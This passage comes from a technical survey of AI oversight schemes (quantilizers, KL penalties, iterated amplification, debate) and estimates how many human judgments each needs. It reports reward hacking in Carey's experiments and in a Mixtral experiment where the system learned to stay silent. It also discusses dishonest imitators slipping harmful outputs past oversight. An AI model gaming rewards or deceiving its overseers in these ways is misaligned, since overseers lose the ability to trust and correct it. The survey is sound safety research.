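- If an action can have unrecorded benefits of up to c, the guaranteed performance falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c for q = 0.01. A person's rare terrible action may be offset, on average, by the unrecorded benefits of their ordinary actions, and a quantilizer might keep the first and discard the second.
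- If unrecorded benefits and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the person has any guarantee.
- If losses are limited but benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure maximization, depending on the numbers.

A quantilizer therefore suits tasks where the main worry is that a plan looks better than it is, but it is less suitable when people do a lot of good that the goal leaves out.

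### Samples and demonstrations

A quantilizer with a model of human behaviour still needs to draw samples from that model. On average it takes 1/q samples to find one action in the top fraction q, or 100 samples for q = 0.01. A batch of 100 will contain no such action 37% of the time, and the quantilizer needs about 460 samples for a 99% chance of finding at least one.

A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N samples and takes the one with the highest score. An action has only N chances to be drawn, so it is at most N times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw. This gives the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The guarantee weakens as N grows, because the highest score is more likely to result from a scoring error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a penalty for unfamiliar answers and proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-N, but only in a simplified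 model that is not meant to represent language models realistically.

If no model exists, a person has to supply the samples. At the earlier price of $3 per query, one action costs about $300 with q = 0.01 and about $3 million with q = 10^(−6). Designers will almost always prefer to collect demonstrations once and train a model on them. But if they train it on only the top demonstrations, as Carey did, they discard most of the data. At q = 0.01, they need 100,000 demonstrations to get 1,000 good examples, which would cost $300,000.

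They also need to know how often people cause the harm in question. For a 0.01-quantilizer's chance of causing a disaster to stay below 1% per action, people must cause that disaster less than once in 10,000 actions. About 30,000 demonstrations without a disaster would establish this with 95% confidence. For q = 10^(−6), it would take about 300 million. Somebody must also be able to recognise a disaster in the demonstrations, which may be hard when the harm is hidden.

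### How far above the human a quantilizer can get

If the scores of a person's actions follow a normal distribution, we can calculate a quantilizer's average score exactly. The table gives it in standard deviations above the person's mean.

| q | Average score above the human mean | Largest possible increase in hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
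| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
| 10^(−6) | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

For letters with a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a 0.01-quantilizer averages about 77 and a one-in-a-million quantilizer about 99. The one-in-a-million quantilizer's gain over the mean is less than twice as large (49 points instead of 27), but its possible hidden harm is 10,000 times greater. Best-of-100 averages about 75, or 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is slightly worse than the 0.01-quantilizer.

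These are gains in the stated utility. If the stated utility and true performance are both normally distributed and have a correlation of only 0.5, the gain in true performance is half as large.

As q shrinks, the benefit grows slowly and the possible harm grows quickly, so there is a best value of q. Suppose the person's actions cause an average hidden harm of 0.01 standard deviations. The best guarantee, performance minus the worst-case hidden harm, is about 1.94 standard deviations above the mean, at q of roughly 1 in 40. At q = 0.01 the guarantee drops to 1.67, and at q = 0.001 it is 6.6 standard deviations below the mean. If the person were a hundred times more careful, the best guarantee would rise only to 3.36.

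A quantilizer may also miss the rare ideas that would be most valuable. With q = 0.01, it has at most a 1% chance of choosing an action that people would take once in 10,000 tries, however good that action is.

### Sequences of actions

The guarantee covers only one choice. If a system quantilizes each step of a task separately, the factors of 1/q multiply. With q = 0.5 over 20 steps, a sequence can become 2^20 (about a million) times as likely. If a disaster requires 20 particular steps and a person takes each with probability one half, the person will cause it about once in a million attempts, but a quantilizer that scores each of those steps highly will cause it every time, although no single step looks unusual. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

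Multiplication matters only when the harm depends on the combination of steps. If each step has a separate hidden harm, doubling the expected harm of every step only doubles the total.

The system can avoid the problem by quantilizing over complete plans. Suppose performance is the sum of 20 independent, normally distributed step scores, and designers will accept a factor of 100 for the whole task. Quantilizing each step separately then requires q = 0.79 and gives a total score 1.6 standard deviations above the human mean, while quantilizing over complete plans allows q = 0.01 and gives a score 2.67 standard deviations above it. But each sample must then be a complete plan, and in a long task a person may need days to demonstrate one.

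Kosoy's quantilal control handles sequences of actions without listing plans. The environment is a finite set of states, with known rules for how actions lead from one to another. Each state has a known reward and an unknown, non-negative penalty. For each state, Kosoy divides the share of time the system spends there by the share a reference policy, such as a human's, spends there, giving later time less weight. The largest of these ratios serves as 1/q. If the human spends 1% of the time in some state and the system spends 5%, the system could incur five times the human's penalty, because the penalty might lie entirely in that state. The best policy maximizes reward minus a constant times the largest ratio.

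This limits total exposure to each state, so small departures at individual steps cannot build up past the limit. Kosoy shows that a computer can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The method assumes that designers know the environment and the reference policy, and that harm adds up state by state. If harm depends on the order of events, each state's description must include the relevant history.

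Kosoy also planned to combine the method with delegative reinforcement learning by using the advisor as the reference policy. The combined method would allow the advisor to make an occasional fatal mistake, and its regret bound would include a term proportional to how often that happened. This would relax one of the least realistic assumptions of her earlier theorem.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses no human data, so its query cost is zero. Its agent moves among states, some of which display a false reward, and divides its time randomly among those that display a high reward. If 100 states display a reward of at least 0.9 and five of them are false, an agent that divides its time equally among the 100 earns an average true reward of at least 0.855. A maximizer might settle in one of the five false states and earn nothing. The guarantee depends on genuine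 high-reward states being common, rather than on people being careful, as in the original method.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks. In each, the system received a stated reward that differed from the true measure of performance:

- **Mountain Car:** A car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the stated reward is how far right it is at each moment. Carey recorded 901 attempts of his own.
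- **Hopper:** A simulated one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the stated reward is how far it leans forward. Two people produced 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours, or one every four seconds.
- **Video Pinball:** The stated reward is the game score, but the designer does not want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it scores indefinitely. The data were 380 games from a public collection of human play.

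Carey compared quantilizers with a pure imitator and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the stated reward, using five training runs for each quantilizer. The maximizers gamed the reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true performance than the maximizers every time.

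The quantilizers did less well against imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger values of q were not. In the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The Video Pinball result is a difficulty for the theory, because that is the only task in which the cost guarantee applies.

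Carey suggests that practice might depart from theory because a quantilizer learns from only a sample of human behaviour, and because the trained network only approximates the distribution it should follow. The small number of top demonstrations probably made both problems worse. The top 1% of the Hopper data is 38 demonstrations, and the top 12.5% of the pinball data is 48 games. The experiments show that staying close to human behaviour can prevent a system from gaming a bad reward, but they give much weaker evidence that quantilization is better than copying people.

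### Penalties for departing from a learned model

LessWrong's short reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. However, developers often use a closely related method when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. They penalize the model for departing from a base model that only predicts text.

The usual measure of how far a system departs from its base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each action the system takes, we calculate how many times more likely the system was to take it than the base model, take the natural logarithm, and average the results to get a divergence in nats. A 0.01-quantilizer is 4.6 nats from its base model.

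A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become, whereas a KL limit restricts only the average departure from the base model. If a system takes a one-in-a-trillion action 1% of the time and otherwise follows the base model, that action becomes ten billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could make no action more than 1.25 times as likely.

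A further problem arises when the base model is only an approximate imitator of the trusted human. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can be close to the imitator while being arbitrarily far from the person. Suppose a person would never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator still scores very well on the usual training measure, because training penalizes it heavily for ruling out things people do and only slightly for allowing things they don't. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

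Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each model, there is a slightly longer one in which the person behaves the same way until some new event, then maximizes reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the imitator has to keep some probability on the longer model. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the longer model would have at least about one millionth of the original model's probability. A system could then wait for the event and maximize reward afterwards, with a total divergence of about 14 nats.

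More demonstrations hardly help, because there is always some simple event that they don't include, and the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The problem also affects quantilizers that use a learned base distribution. If that distribution gives the inhuman behaviour a one-in-a-million chance, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most about a one-in-10,000 chance of producing it, but at q = 10^(−6) the upper bound reaches 1 and no longer provides any protection.

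Cohen and colleagues also tested the argument on a small scale using Mixtral, an openly available language model. The system played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the base model. With a budget of 20 nats for the conversation, the system learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a safe, neutral score of 0.5. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none. With 10 nats, the system did the same less reliably.

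A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour found in one conversation in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to students with repeated silence even that often. GPT-3.5, another language model, rated the base model's transcripts better than the 20-nat system's 89% of the time. The budget has to cover the whole conversation, since longer conversations with the same budget had at least as high a proportion of empty replies.

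The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple, inhuman behaviour from an imitator. It does not test whether the best ways to maximize reward are simple, and Cohen and colleagues say that the systems available at the time were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

They instead measure how far the system departs from the cautious imitator described in the previous section. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so a system is at least as close to the person as it is to the imitator. When the models disagree too much for the system to act, it asks for help.

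This again requires a person to be available to answer queries, which quantilization did not. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. They also accept a lower ceiling, and expect the method to allow performance well above human level but not the best possible.

### Constrained agents and the status quo

A system with limited optimization may still be better than no system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment perfectly but has only an approximate statement of what its designer wants. The paper's baseline is the best result from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained control network will probably fall over and do little harm.

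Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain. The bound multiplies a factor for how hard it is to identify a safe outcome by a factor for how unlikely any particular outcome is to be achievable. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale up to 1, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01, and even a capable agent has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to bring about a given outcome. The objective then needs at least 2.3 billion bits. If designers supply these bits through comparisons that cost $3 each and provide at most one bit, they must pay at least about $7 billion. With a one-in-a-million chance, the minimum falls to about $7 million, so the theorem's practical importance depends heavily on this probability. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher, because a single outcome of a complex task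 might take terabytes to describe.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. People's preferences probably generalize better than that, which would reduce the number of queries needed.

Their other, more encouraging main result is that, however little information the designer provides, some combination of objective and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than the baseline, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. A weak hint about which harmless policies are better is enough for a small improvement if the agent follows it only a little way. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right penalty, and the penalty measures departure from uninformed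 policies, not from human behaviour. Marklund and colleagues also note that such constraints limit how much value the system can produce. They suggest that an agent might do better if it kept learning the designer's preferences while it worked, partly by asking about outcomes it was unsure of.

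## Iterated amplification: dividing a question among many short human judgments

Quantilizers and agents that ask for help mostly choose among actions a person might take. Christiano designed iterated amplification for questions no single person could answer well, so each overseer does only a small part of the work.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A model trained to imitate people's judgments would copy their mistakes, and training on real outcomes would mean waiting ten years for data. A person could instead ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. The cost question can be divided into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Someone must still make a value judgment about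 how to weigh cost against usefulness.

### The tree of questions and the shortcut through it

In the idealised version, every subquestion goes to another person, who can consult further people in the same way until the questions are easy enough to answer directly. If each question has b subquestions and there are d levels of them below the original question, the number of human steps is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d

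If each question is split into ten subquestions, down through six levels, a single answer takes 1,111,111 steps. At five minutes each, they take about 93,000 hours, or 46 years of full-time work for one person. At $60 an hour, the answer costs $5.6 million, and a seventh level would make it ten times as expensive.

Amplification keeps the person at the top and replaces everyone below with copies of the current model. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. The loop has four steps:

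1. The human reads a question and asks a first subquestion.
2. A copy of the model answers it, and the human uses the answer to choose the next subquestion.
3. After a set number of subquestions, the human gives a final answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that final answer directly, which is the distillation step, and start again with the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the human can answer without help. Once it has learned those, the human can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. Each round ideally adds a level to the tree. After six rounds, one human step and ten calls to the model would replace the million-step tree.

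Training needs many examples, however. A human spending five minutes on each of a million examples would need 83,000 hours, nearly as long as the full tree would take. The learned imitator of the overseer therefore produces most of the training data, and the human supplies only enough examples to keep the imitator accurate.

### The 2018 experiments

In the original test of this loop, Christiano and colleagues trained small neural networks from scratch on five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph of 64 points. In another puzzle, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items is applied 32 times. A hand-written program, standing in for the human, split this into two questions, first where the item would be after 16 shuffles and then where an item in that position would be after another 16.

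The program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions, depending on the puzzle. If a person had supplied them at five minutes each, the hardest puzzle would have taken 2,000 hours. Ordinary supervised learning, which trains the model on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples, roughly a thousand times as many expert queries as amplification. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Christiano and colleagues consider the result a success, because correct answers would not be available for the tasks they ultimately care about.

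Accuracy fell slightly with each level of depth, since each correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. The puzzles also split neatly into subquestions, and the training questions already covered every subquestion the program might ask. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can split up real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways they would do it. They expect realistic tasks to need far more examples.

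When a program takes the human's place, amplification speeds up a slow algorithm. The full tree for 32 shuffles has 63 questions, and doubling the number of shuffles roughly doubles the size of the tree. The amplified program makes only two or three calls to the model, regardless of the number of shuffles, because the model has already learned the smaller cases.

Christiano made a broader version of this point in a 2018 discussion of whether an AI system could safely learn corrigibility, or willingness to accept human correction. He argued that if researchers found an algorithm that was safe but exponentially slow, amplification could make it competitive. A critic replied that such a scheme would need no human overseer, and that any other good way to approximate the algorithm would work as well. Christiano agreed, but knew of no other method likely to compete with deep reinforcement learning.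 He gave this outcome about a 50% chance, if amplification worked at all.

The query cost would then be close to zero, but nobody has such an algorithm. It might also become unsafe when distilled, since Christiano and colleagues note that a trained model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the decomposition it learned from.

### Experiments with people

Two experiments tested whether people can divide up real work. In the first, which ran from September to November 2018, players worked on programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. According to *Solving math problems by relay*, the groups solved some problems but were less efficient than one person working alone.

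One player recalls receiving ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A short time limit is inefficient when the work can't be divided into such jobs. If each player needs eight of the ten minutes to catch up, an hour of new work takes thirty players and five hours of paid time. One of the organisers thought the experiment showed little about the larger question, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulties.

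The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each participant saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. The claim counted as false if the combined estimate for any step was too low.

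The analysis covers 2,722 judgments on 49 claims. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the best settings for combining participants' estimates, accuracy was 65% when they saw the claim with quotations and 69% when the argument also had subclaims. With subclaims, participants together accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones.

Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and the 69% falls to 59% and 55% under two other settings it reports. It also found no significant difference between the shorter and longer arguments. The longer ones needed about 32 judgments per claim instead of 7, so the improvement from the extra human work may be due to chance.

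Many mistakes happened because the important evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the whole review but hard to show in a short quotation. Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. Ought proposed simpler steps and larger trees, both of which would require more queries.

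### Errors and the cost of correcting them

Larger trees also give people more chances to make a mistake. Ought hoped to reach arguments with five levels. If each claim had about three subclaims, as in the experiment, such an argument would have about 150 steps. To accept a true claim even half the time, the judges would have to pass each valid step about 99.5% of the time.

The usual remedy is to ask several people the same question. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, analyse a rule that keeps collecting answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

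1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table applies this rule to the tree of 1,111,111 human steps, aiming for a 90% chance that every step is right. It assumes that mistakes are independent and each judgment takes five minutes.

| Chance that one judgment is right | Lead required (k) | Average judgments per step | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 4 | 380,000 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 | 930,000 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 | 18.5 million |

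Redundancy grows slowly with the size of the tree. When judgments are 90% accurate, a tree ten times larger needs a lead of nine votes instead of eight. Branching and depth therefore matter more than accuracy, as long as people are right much more often than not. Debate reduces both branching and depth, because the two debaters identify the branch they disagree on and the judge follows only that branch.

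Voting fails if most people make the same mistake, because adding votes then makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Ought's results suggest this is a realistic danger. Its participants tended to believe what they read, and for most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim.

Language models meet the conditions for voting on at least one kind of task. Meyerson and colleagues used them to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the system collected answers from separate model calls, discarded those whose format suggested confusion, and used the voting rule to choose among the rest. It completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models. Without voting, a system with a 1% error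 rate per move would be expected to fail after about a hundred moves.

### How language models choose their own subquestions

Meyerson and colleagues fixed the steps in advance, and each step had a definite right answer. Questions about transit policy don't come with predetermined steps or definite right answers, so the person or model that splits the question has to find a useful way to divide it.

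*Recursive Language Models* (2025) leaves the splitting to the model. The system keeps a long document outside the model's input, and the model writes code to search it, cut it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The models often recovered from a poor first split, but the first split still affected overall performance. Worked examples improved both the first split and the final results.

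In the same work, a model with 8 billion parameters improved after training on recorded runs of a much larger model, which is a form of distillation. In amplification, the teacher is a human helped by copies of the student, so this result does not show that a model can keep improving over repeated rounds of training on answers it helped a human produce.

By default, these systems went only one level deep, compared with the six levels of the example tree. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a replication with two other models, describes models making redundant calls, which led to long delays, malformed output and a huge increase in generated text. Unnecessary subquestions would cause the same problem in a human tree, where they would use up hours of people's time.

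Training a model to split questions well is difficult because feedback usually comes from how well the parts are solved. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that this feedback does not show whether they were the right parts to create. In its method, the model that delegates a subtask first writes weighted criteria for success, so it cannot adjust them later to suit the result. However, a single model sets the criteria and does the work, whereas in amplification the human's choices define what counts as a good answer. None of these language-model experiments includes a human overseer, so they are evidence about what decomposition can achieve but not about whether it is safe.

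### Whether short judgments can add up to expert insight

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote the best-known critique of the scheme. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* presents his objections with Christiano's replies between them.

Yudkowsky imagines a large number of workers who each live for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and clever enough to learn algebra by evening. He doubts that they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that depends on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. The workers might succeed by following rules that together run a more intelligent program, but none of them would understand that program. Their good intentions would therefore not affect what it did, just as a person who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters without knowing Chinese cannot use those rules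 to order the meal they want.

Christiano agrees that safe parts do not guarantee a safe whole. His plan is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. He also accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expects people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. He thinks the disagreement is about how far thinking can be decomposed, and he would settle it by experiment. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but conceded that machine learning at the time was far from able to develop new algorithms.

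The relay and film-review experiments don't settle this, because they tested small groups and shallow trees, and nobody had worked out good ways to split the work. They do show that inexperienced people find it hard to divide work into self-contained pieces, even when one person could do the whole job.

Some skills may be impossible to divide. Christiano's 2018 announcement *Prize for probable problems*, which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, lists obstacles that he thought might be fatal. The first is that important parts of human thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to decompose safely. A commenter suggested creative insight as an example, because a solution may come to someone after years of thought, and they can't delegate steps that they can't report. Christiano replied that copying such expertise raises different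 problems from those of reinforcement learning, and that not all of them have clean answers.

A longer time limit would help with some of this, but replacing eight-hour days with 160-hour months would yield only one-twentieth as many examples for the same budget. Yudkowsky recalls Christiano saying that people could work for only a day at a time because developers could not collect enough examples of month-long work.

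Short tasks are also meant to improve security, since a person who sees only a small message is harder to manipulate. According to one of the prize-winning comments, this protects the individuals better than the system. If the people together can carry out any computation, a malicious input could make them run a harmful program even though no single message looks suspicious. The comment adds that such an input may be harder for the group to detect when each person sees less.

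### Whether distillation preserves safety

A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. Yudkowsky finds this the most promising idea in the proposal, but doubts that developers could make the imitation accurate enough. He gives the example of Go, where it is harder to build a program that a scholar cannot tell apart from a great player than one that beats that player. A model that imitates people precisely might therefore have to be more capable than they are, and would already be dangerous if its goals differed from theirs.

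He also asks how quickly safety is lost as the imitation becomes less exact. A copy slightly less intelligent than the original may be just as safe, but one that merely seems human to a human examiner could do any harm the examiner fails to notice. In one of his examples, a program solves Rubik's Cubes correctly while using the computer's memory to send phone signals. It would pass any test that checks only whether the cube is solved.

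Christiano replies that he does not rely on perfect imitation. He wants imperfect models to be less competent than people without being less safe, and he would add two further methods to achieve this:

- **Informed oversight:** a more capable overseer examines the model's internal reasoning as well as its answers. Hubinger's version of the scheme includes oversight of this kind, with the amplified human checking the model as training proceeds.
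- **Worst-case training:** developers look for situations in which the model would be especially likely to behave badly, or for evidence that it never would.

Christiano says that both problems are hard, and that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. The safety of distillation therefore depends on methods that the 2018 experiments did not test.

The two also disagree about how many human queries it would take to catch a dishonest imitator. Yudkowsky supposes that developers train many candidates and compare their predictions with what real people do. A dishonest candidate needs to move only a millionth of its probability to harmful messages, so each comparison shifts the odds against it by about one part in a million. A million comparisons change the odds by a factor of only 2.7, and reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million. With a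 million candidates, he puts the figure at 14 million. Each comparison uses a day of a person's thinking, so at eight hours a day and $60 an hour, 14 million comparisons would cost about $6.7 billion.

Christiano's best guess is that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of samples per bad candidate would be enough. He gives no proof but calls this a tricky but probably manageable mathematical problem. Even one sample for each of a million bad candidates would take a million days and cost $480 million. He said that needing a million people would not by itself rule out the approach, but by then he had become pessimistic about training large groups of competing imitators and preferred methods that inspect a single model.

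Yudkowsky, a critic of Christiano's approach, could accept a safe system that was twenty times slower than its rivals, while Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly prevent developers from adopting it. The 2018 experiments doubled computation, which is well within both limits, but that figure doesn't include the computation for informed oversight or worst-case training.

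## Debate: how few judgments can settle a dispute

Amplification requires an answer to every branch of a question, but in debate the judge follows only the disputed branch and rules on a single step. Theorems about debate establish how small that step can be and how capable the debaters must be to find it.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge limited to polynomial work can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Polynomial work grows as a fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

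*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches why this works. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a program will answer yes after 2^100 steps. She writes down what the program's memory will contain at the halfway point. If her claim is false, there must be an error in the first half or the second, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then writes down the memory at the middle of that half, and they repeat the process. After 100 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

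At a billion steps per second, the program would take 40 trillion years to run. Unless Alice has a shortcut, she can't know what the memory contains halfway through without running it, so the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that even a very advanced AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems. They expect its advantage over people to come mostly from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned. If they are right, we can infer little from the size of PSPACE about which real tasks a person could oversee through debate.

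### Cross-examination on a small circuit

Cross-examination is a form of debate in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single error. It is convenient to describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. The circuit below outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1. Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so the correct output is 1, but Alice claims it is 0.

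| Gate | Rule | Correct value | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a AND b | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | a OR b | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | c AND gate 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (output) | gate 1 OR gate 3 | 1 | 0 |

Bob points to gate 3. The judge reads Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs, c and gate 2. Both inputs are 1, so gate 3, an AND gate, should output 1. Alice wrote 0, so she loses.

Alice can only move the error to another gate. If she had also written 0 for gate 2, her value for gate 3 would have been consistent, but gate 2 would have been wrong because a is 1. When her output is correct and she fills in every gate honestly, Bob has no wrong gate to point to.

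The judge reads two bits to learn which of the four gates Bob means, then three more for the gate and its inputs. That makes five bits, more than the three needed to read a, b and c directly. In larger circuits, the method reduces how much the judge has to read. With a billion gates, Bob's pointer takes 30 bits and the check still takes three, so the judge reads 33.

### How many bits the judge must read

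The 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide it correctly. The count includes bits of the input and bits of the debaters' messages. For a problem with n input bits, and with logarithms to base 2, they prove three main results:

- If the answer can depend on every input bit, the judge must read at least log n bits.
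- If a circuit with s gates can solve the problem, log s + 3 bits are enough.
- The problems that a judge can decide with O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with one addition: the computer may use a polynomial-length set of notes that depends on the length of the input but not on its content.

The first result follows from counting the bits the judge might read. After reading a bit, the judge chooses between at most two options for the next one, depending on whether the bit was 0 or 1. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has fewer than 2^ℓ bits it might read. If every one of the n input bits might matter, all n must be among them.

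The second result is cross-examination. For example, whether a million bits contain an even number of 1s depends on every bit, and a circuit of about a million gates can compute the answer, so the judge needs at least 20 bits and at most 23.

For the third result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge. The judge in the 2018 theorem does polynomial work, so a polynomial-size circuit can do the same work. Alice writes out the value of every gate in this circuit, Bob points to one, and a judge who does much less work checks that gate. In the other direction, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits has a polynomial number of places to look, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do and serve as the notes.

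For a million-bit input, the paper says that verification takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This figure is the lower bound, since log₂ 1,000,000 is 19.9, and it leaves out the constant in O(log n). The method above needs 43 bits if the original judge's work takes n² gates and 63 if it takes n³, which are still very small numbers. Letting the judge choose at random where to look, and accepting an error rate of up to a third, would save at most about three bits.

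Proving that any practical problem needs many more bits than the minimum may be hard. A proof that some efficiently solvable problem needs log n + 6 bits (26 for a million-bit input) would imply that any circuit solving that problem needs at least 8n gates, while the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem is about 5n.

The count covers only what the judge reads. For a circuit with n³ gates and a million-bit input, Alice has to write 10^18 values, which would take 32 years at a billion per second, and Bob has to check them. Both debaters again have unlimited computing power in these theorems. The paper leaves open whether a logarithmic count is possible when their computing power is limited.

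### How many human judgments a debate needs

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, count how many times the judge has to ask a person for a judgment. An algorithm does the rest of the judge's work. They have in mind tasks such as drafting a law or contract, in which a passage is right or wrong depending on how people would interpret it. The debaters can predict human judgments, but the judge consults real people to make sure that humans would agree with the result.

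The name "doubly efficient" refers to the effort of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem without a debate takes time T, the honest debater needs time of order T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. In the 2018 protocol, the honest debater might need unlimited computing power, and the number of judgments could grow as a power of T.

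In the simplest case, people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice writes out all her reasoning, including every judgment she expects a person to make. Bob points to one step, and if that step is a human judgment, the judge asks a person. In the earlier amplification example, an answer took 1,111,111 human steps and cost $5.6 million. If Alice can write out that whole tree and Bob can check it, one five-minute judgment settles the dispute for $5.

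The main requirement is that the debaters can produce such a written argument, with reasoning that people could verify step by step given enough time. A system that relies on hunches it can't put into words would not qualify, even if its hunches are very good.

### Noisy judgments and the constant K

People often disagree, so a question such as "Is this clause fair?" may have a 70% chance of a yes. In the version of the protocol for noisy judgments, Alice goes through the computation and states the probability of a yes at each step. The two debaters then jointly draw a random number to decide the outcome of that step, so that neither can rig it. If Bob objects to one of Alice's probabilities, the judge asks many people about that step and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability.

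Small errors in the probabilities could add up over a long computation, so the required precision depends on a constant K. If each judgment's probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most Kε. K is 1 when the answer depends on one judgment, and close to 100 when 100 nearly certain judgments must all be yes.

The number of judgments grows as K², so it is constant only if K stays fixed as tasks get longer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol with its constants. The judge takes 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. If the logarithm is natural, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgments when K = 1, or $60 million at $3 each, and about 200 billion judgments when K = 100.

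A less cautious analysis would reduce these figures, but they would still be large. With K = 1, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's stated probability. By a standard statistical calculation, estimating a probability near one half that precisely with 99% confidence takes about 600,000 judgments. So for noisy questions, a constant number of judgments can still be far too many.

### Why the two counts differ

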